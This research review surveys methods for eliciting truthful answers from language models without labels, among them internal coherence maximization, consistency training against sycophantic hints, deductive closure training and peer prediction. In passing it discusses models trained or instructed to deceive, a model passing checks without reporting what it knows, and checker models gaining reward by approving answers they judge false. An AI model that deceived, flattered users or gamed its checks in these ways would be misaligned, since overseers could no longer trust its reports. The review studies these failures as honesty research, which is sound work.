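A newer method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), relies on much richer relations between answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). They give a large set of unlabeled statements to a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained on ratings. An algorithm then searches for "true" and "false" labels that fit together, and the researchers train the model on those labels.

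The score for a set of labels D is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled examples}) \; - \; I(D)$$

where x_i is a statement, y_i is its label, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high if the model can confidently guess each label after seeing all the others. I(D) counts contradictions under simple rules, for instance that two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct. Without this penalty, giving every statement the same label could score well, because the labels would be very easy to predict.

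Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests for it, and the reverse of each. Requiring each statement and its reverse to get opposite labels leaves four possible sets of labels. One set makes honesty and correct code the harmless options, while another makes lying and cheating the harmless ones. These two sets are equally consistent, and each follows a single idea, since the second would be right if "harmless" meant "harmful". The first scores higher because it fits the meaning of "harmless" that the model has already learned.

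There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search builds one up gradually:

- It starts with a few examples, typically eight, and labels them at random.
- It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the existing ones.
- If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of labeling the two conflicting examples and keeps the one that scores best.
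- It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.

The last step helps the search escape from an early mistake. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has about a 61 percent chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2 percent chance at the thousandth. When they deliberately started the search with eight wrong labels, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

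ICM was tested on Llama 3 models. The table's columns give the accuracy of models trained on different labels, except the last, which gives the accuracy of a CCS probe.

| Task | ICM labels | Correct labels | Labels from people | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |
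| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | – |

On the last task, people were right only about 60 percent of the time, so the method found knowledge that people lacked. Wen and colleagues also used it to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, that assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model judged the comparison, so the result is better evidence of agreement with Anthropic's usual standard than of truthfulness.

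These results are much stronger than those of CCS, but the rules about contradictions account for little of the difference. When Wen and colleagues removed those rules, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, though on the task of choosing between replies, the search nearly always gave every example the same label. They conclude that mutual predictability matters most and suggest that it may enforce subtler kinds of consistency that simple rules can't express.

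Mutual predictability depends on what the model already believes. To test this, Wen and colleagues replaced the ICM labels with correct labels that they had randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Models given these labels did substantially worse. Wen and colleagues suspect that the mistakes in the ICM labels fitted the model's own idea of the task. If so, some of the errors that ICM leaves in place are falsehoods that cohere with what the model already believes, and further searching would not remove them.

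A theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), supports this account. It treats ICM, debate and related methods as ways of finding the set of answers to which a pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. It proves that a model can improve itself this way when its initial probabilities closely approximate the process that generated the data. So the search needs no labels, but it succeeds only because pretraining has already supplied most of the information it needs.

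Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM should fail. They invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. The labels for "mentions the sun" are perfectly consistent and easy to predict from one another. But nothing indicated to the model that these labels were connected with the quality of a poem, and ICM did no better than guessing.

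### Stress tests in 2026

In the poem task, the model had little reason to represent the intended answer as poem quality. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied a more worrying case, where the model may well know the truth but something else is more prominent. They tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models.

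They tested a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, from *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues. It puts a model's own labels into a prompt as examples, asks the model to label the data again, and repeats. Its labels are about as accurate as ICM's, so the two methods probably share some weaknesses, but ICM might do better on some of the tests.

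In the first test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. Canavan and colleagues marked one solution at random with a distracting feature. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when the feature was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of grammatical tense. None of the three features was evidence of which solution was correct, so the difference presumably comes from how much the model attends to each.

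Another experiment used political statements with two independent labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, all the methods found it. When it asked about accuracy, almost all still gave answers that matched leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions. A developer who used one of the other methods to check facts would get consistent answers about political leaning instead.

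The second challenge was unbalanced data. Canavan and colleagues tried to detect malicious sequences of computer commands after training on examples, at least 99 percent of which were safe. No method that learned from those examples had an AUROC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained only on labeled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Imbalance didn't always hurt performance. On mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well as usual or better when every one was wrong.

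The final experiment mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. All the methods were about equally confident about both, even those that judged the mathematics well. The confidence term in CCS encourages confidence about the opinions, because it penalizes a probe for answering 0.5 even when 0.5 is the right answer.

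Combining several methods, or adding some labeled easy questions, helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues point out that developers would mostly use such methods where they have no correct answers to check against, so a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm. Some of their datasets are artificial, and they did not test methods that fine-tune the model or use more sophisticated consistency rules.

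### When truth is the most prominent consistent feature

The methods succeed when truth, or whatever else the developer wants, is already the most prominent consistent feature for the model. The film reviews are the best evidence for this, because adding a few sentences about Alice and her opinion made the probes find that opinion instead, while the reviews, the model and the loss stayed the same. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would, as expected if both find whatever is most prominent.

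One weakness of this explanation is that researchers usually infer prominence from the results. Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning is more prominent than accuracy, and their evidence is that the methods found it. Without a separate measure of prominence, developers can't use the idea to predict whether a method will work on a new set of questions.

The TruthfulQA result supports the view that consistency favors truth, since ICM reached 90.9 percent on questions that many people answer wrongly. But other people have already exposed these misconceptions, and a model has probably read the corrections. A belief that nearly everyone holds and nobody has corrected would be a much harder test. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that a model would then favor the falsehood because it is more common, at least if the falsehood was coherent. Guessing a blogger's gender doesn't test this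 either. People were bad at it, but there is no indication that they shared a coherent false theory that the model could have learned instead.

Pretrained models may also be the easier case. Extensive training on ratings encourages a model to represent what raters believe, which could make those beliefs more prominent relative to the truth. ICM's results come from models without that training, so they don't show how well ICM would work after it.

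Anchor questions, whose answers have been verified, can help distinguish the truth from another consistent feature. If Alice's opinion is random, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the truth on all ten verified reviews, so ten anchors would almost always be enough to tell the two apart. Raters' beliefs are harder to separate from the truth this way, because raters tend to be right about the things they can verify.

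## What happens when consistency is rewarded in training

Developers who reward consistency want to change the answers a network gives, which searching for truth inside the network doesn't do. Only training experiments can show whether the new answers are more truthful. Paul Christiano proposed one in 2021, and researchers have since trained models for several kinds of agreement.

### A test with French sentences

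In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano proposes testing his French example on a real model that has learned to predict both languages but has seen few translations. Developers can check its answers about French grammar in a textbook and about word meanings in a dictionary, so they reward those answers for accuracy. They act as if they can't check answers about tone, and reward those only for being plausible and coherent. A claim that the word *fin* makes the author seem sad would count as plausible even if it were wrong.

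After training, bilingual judges mark the model's answers about tone. A wrong answer might only show that the model doesn't understand tone, so Christiano suggests comparing it with a second copy that was also trained to answer accurately about tone. Suppose the second copy is right 90 percent of the time. If the first copy is right 88 percent of the time, it also reports honestly on a subject that nobody checked during training. If it is right only 60 percent of the time but sounds just as convincing, it has learned to pass the checks without reporting what it knows.

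Christiano thought that convincing but false answers would challenge the most optimistic views of alignment, and that accurate answers should make pessimists less pessimistic. The answers might also be bad in ways that satisfy no one, which would suggest more ordinary failures of generalization. He guessed that training on grammar and definitions alone would not be enough. He thought adding plausibility or coherence was much more promising, but put the chance of a strong positive result at only about 50 percent.

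Even a positive result might be misleading. The text a model learns from contains many honest explanations of French and few convincing false ones, so the model might answer accurately because such answers are familiar. Familiarity would not help it with questions that no person can answer. Christiano's solution was to repeat the test in another domain, for instance with a model that plays StarCraft and has to explain its games without having read anything about it.

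The study of censored Chinese models by Casademunt and colleagues tested something close to half of this design. Training a model on honest answers about unrelated topics made it more honest about censored ones. But nobody rewarded plausible or coherent answers about the censored topics, so the result doesn't show what rewarding them would add. Honest answers about history are presumably also common in the text the models learned from.

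### The same answer with and without a hint

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5-Turbo not to change its answer to suit the person asking. They first asked it a question on its own and recorded its reasoning and answer. They then added a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B, and trained the model to give the recorded response anyway:

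$$\text{loss} = -\log \pi(y \mid \text{question with hint}), \qquad y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid \text{question alone})$$

Here π₀ is the model before this training and π is the model during it. The researchers chose the suggested answer at random and never needed to know the correct one.

Before training, a user's suggestion made the model 23 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong answer it suggested. After training, the increase was 3 points, compared with 16 for a control model trained on its own answers to plain questions. The training also reduced the average effect of eight other biases it had not included, from 43 points to 27.

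Some of the errors this training removed would have been hard for a rater to spot. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a coherent argument for the suggested wrong answer in 27.2 percent of its responses to biased prompts. Training reduced this to 15.1 percent. A rater who saw only one of these responses and couldn't check its premises might well have approved it, but it conflicted with the answer the model gave without the suggestion. This is good evidence that comparing answers can catch falsehoods that rating them separately would reward.

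The model that Chua and colleagues trained did not become more accurate on plain questions, scoring 61.5 percent after training compared with 62.9 percent before. Its answers also did not become more consistent across rewordings of the same question. Chua and colleagues did not study consistency between different questions that depend on the same fact, which they left to future work.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to newer models. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested, and its accuracy on MMLU questions without a suggestion.

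| Model | Avoids the suggestion, before and after | Accuracy without a suggestion, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% | 61.0% → 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% | 76.9% → 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% | 81.4% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% | 90.3% → 89.1% |

Training the model to have the same activations with and without the hint reduced its agreement with wrong suggestions about as much as training it to give the same answers.

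Both methods treat the model's behavior on the plain question as the standard, so they aim only to make its answers to hinted questions as accurate as its plain answers. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training assumes good behavior on plain prompts and could make a model consistently unsafe. They avoided this by keeping only prompts that the model already handled safely. To filter prompts for truth in the same way, developers would have to know which answers were true.

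In the earlier example of a model trained on ratings, the reference model is truthful 80 percent of the time and 70 percent of askers believe the falsehood. Suppose developers train the model on these ratings, then use consistency training to make it answer people who state their belief the same way it answers people who don't. The table shows how often people who state their belief hear the truth.

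| Weight β on staying close to the reference model | After training on ratings | After consistency training as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 7% |

When β is 0.5, the answer to the plain question is still usually true, so giving it to everyone helps. When β is 0.1, that answer has become the popular falsehood because of the ratings. Consistency training then leads the model to give the falsehood to most of the 30 percent of askers who had been hearing the truth because they already believed it.

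### Training on statements that fit together

Deductive closure training links different statements, which makes it closer to the cross-question reward. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, start with a statement that a model has produced. They ask the same model for other statements that would follow from it or contradict it, and how likely each statement is to be true. They then choose the most probable set of "true" and "false" labels that breaks no rule:

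$$T^* = \arg\max_T \; c(T) \prod_j P(t_j \mid r_j)$$

where r_j is a statement, t_j is its label, and c(T) is 1 if the labels T are consistent and 0 if they aren't. Finally, they train the model on the result.

The made-up example below starts with the statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If that statement is true, the second must be true and the third false.

| Statement | Probability of being true, first model | Second model |
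|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 60% | 60% |
| Australia's parliament meets in Sydney | 20% | 70% |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 70% | 30% |

For the first model, accepting the starting statement scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036, while the best labels that reject it score 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224, so training corrects the error. For the second model, accepting it scores 0.294 and rejecting it scores at most 0.196, so training reinforces all three errors. Both models are equally confident that Sydney is the capital, but the second has other false beliefs that support this one.

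Akyürek and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. Accuracy rose from 71.7 to 83.5 percent, although the model was given no correct labels. When they skipped the step that selects consistent labels, accuracy reached only 77.5 percent. But training on the starting statements alone, without related ones, raised accuracy to 80.0 percent, which was not significantly worse than the full method. Much of the gain may therefore have come from training the model on its own judgments of individual statements.

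The model also contradicted itself less. Among 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, the share in which it accepted both fell from 34.4 to 19.2 percent. A version that generated only contradictions lowered the share to 12.0 percent but was slightly less accurate on these claims, at 72.0 percent compared with 73.0.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method, without the step that selects consistent labels, improves the answer to a question if related answers are usually correct and a correct related answer makes the model sufficiently more likely to get the question right. For instance, if at least 80 percent of related answers are correct, a correct one has to raise a 60 percent chance of success to at least 75 percent. The second condition probably fails for an isolated fact, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

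### Consistency around a false story

The same method can spread falsehoods. Akyürek and colleagues also used it to teach a model new claims, which they labeled true regardless of how likely the model rated them. Many were deliberately false, like the claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom. The test questions required the model to combine a new claim with something else it had learned.

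After ordinary training on ten such facts, the model gave the answers that followed from them 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 41.7 percent after the best version of deductive closure training. With 1,000 facts, the figures were 4.1 and 15.4 percent. Even with deductive closure training, then, the model missed most of the answers that followed. But nothing in the method favored the truth once the starting statements were false, and Akyürek and colleagues warn that others could use it to make models produce "(logically consistent) false facts".

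Training can also make a model stay in character as a fictional person. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) wanted models to play patients, students and conversation partners so that developers could test other systems on them. Without such training, models tended to drift out of character. For example, a simulated patient with depression might become cheerful after a single reply from the therapist.

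Abdulhai and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a description of the person to play, and rewarded it when a larger model judged that its lines fitted the description. They report that this reduced inconsistency by over 55 percent overall. Compared with the model before this training, consistency with the description rose by 58.5 percent in open conversation, 37.6 percent when the model played a patient, and 20.6 percent when it played a student.

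A language model has no depression or school lessons to report, so the reward did not depend on whether what it wrote about its life was true. But this task was easier than keeping up a lie of its own, because the model could read the description throughout the conversation, and the reward for each line was based on its consistency with that description, not on its consistency with the model's other lines. The description worked like an anchor question with a fictional answer.

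Before training, Abdulhai and colleagues tested three models in three roles, and in seven of the nine combinations the model's own lines scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for agreement with each other, so contradictions between lines were not the main problem. The study therefore shows that training can make a model keep to a false story it has been given, but not that a model rewarded only for avoiding contradictions would invent one.

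The researchers also point out that their reward may penalize a character for changing their mind for good reason. A consistency reward in ordinary training could similarly penalize a model for correcting an earlier mistake.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction compares answers from several models. Economists who study incentives developed it to get honest reports when nobody can check them. It relies on the idea that an informed, honest answer helps predict what others will answer. For instance, someone who has solved a difficult problem can often guess where other people will go wrong.

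In the version used by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, several participant models answer the same question. A separate expert model estimates the probability of one participant's answer, then estimates it again after reading another participant's. The score for answer A_s is

$$S_s = \sum_{t,j} \left[\log P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P_j(A_t)\right]$$

where t runs over the answers to be predicted and j over the experts. If reading A_s raises the expert's probability for another answer from 20 to 50 percent, A_s earns about 0.92. If the probability falls to 10 percent, it loses about 0.69.

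Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is an equilibrium when all the models start with the same expectations about one another's answers. No model gains by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward. An honest answer here reports what the model believes, so reporting a misconception that every model shares would also count as honest.

To test peer prediction in training, researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores to answers with low ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Having the same small model judge each answer directly worked less well, as did using a judge with 7 billion parameters.

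The answers in this experiment came from three honest copies of Llama-3.1-8B and one instructed to deceive. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants earned more than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still earned more when half the group was deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

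The smaller expert may do better because it can't solve the problem itself and has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer does more damage to its prediction. How well the method works also depends on the subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Common misconceptions are mostly a matter of general knowledge, so the negative correlation there is a serious weakness for using the method against false beliefs that raters share.

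*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why rewarding simple agreement is not enough. If a model that writes answers and a model that checks them are rewarded more for agreeing, the checker can get a higher reward by accepting an answer it judges false. The paper instead uses several checkers and a different reward rule. Each pair of checkers labels two batches of answers "correct" or "wrong". For each batch, the rule multiplies the number of answers both called correct by the number both called wrong, then subtracts the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. The pair's reward is the product of the two batch results.

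Suppose that in each batch, two honest checkers agree that three answers are correct and two are wrong, and disagree about a sixth. The table shows what happens if one checker changes its behavior.

| What the checker reports | First batch | Second batch | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own judgment | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| "Correct" every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The opposite of its judgment | −6 | −6 | 36 |

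The rule removes the incentive to approve everything, but a checker that always reports the opposite of its judgment scores as high as an honest one. The search for consistent features inside networks had the same problem, because the truth and its exact opposite scored equally. Chen and colleagues keep each checker close to a reference policy, such as a truthful one, and that policy has to rule out the reversed answers because the scoring rule can't. They report accuracy gains of over 10 percent compared with existing methods. They did not fine-tune the models' weights, so those gains don't show what the rule would do as a training reward.

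### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a model trained on a per-answer reward with a copy trained on a cross-question reward, with the same rater errors in both. The closest is the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, which used the same small model either to judge each answer alone or to predict one answer from another (peer prediction). But it compared different models' answers to one question, not one model's answers to different questions. Peer prediction also had access to honest participants' answers when it scored each response, so its advantage may have come from that extra information rather than from comparing answers.

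Removing the consistency step from deductive closure training is a closer test of what rules between statements add, and the rules helped. In the forecasting study by Yuan and colleagues, however, a model trained on real outcomes was just as accurate without its consistency penalty. Neither study involved raters who approve of falsehoods.

A direct test could use questions like those about the shop's stock, where researchers know the truth and can choose what the manager wrongly believes. Her mistakes would conflict with each other in one condition and fit together in the other. The researchers would train copies of the same model on her ratings, with λ set to zero for some and above 1 for the rest, then count each copy's true answers.

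If the arithmetic carries over to real training, the penalty should stop the model from repeating all of her beliefs in the first condition and make no difference in the second. It is harder to predict what the model will do instead in the first condition, because several false sets of answers get the same reward as the truth. The researchers should also keep some rules out of training and test the model on them afterward, because a model that learns to follow one rule may still break the others. The training against hints, for example, did not improve consistency across rewordings.
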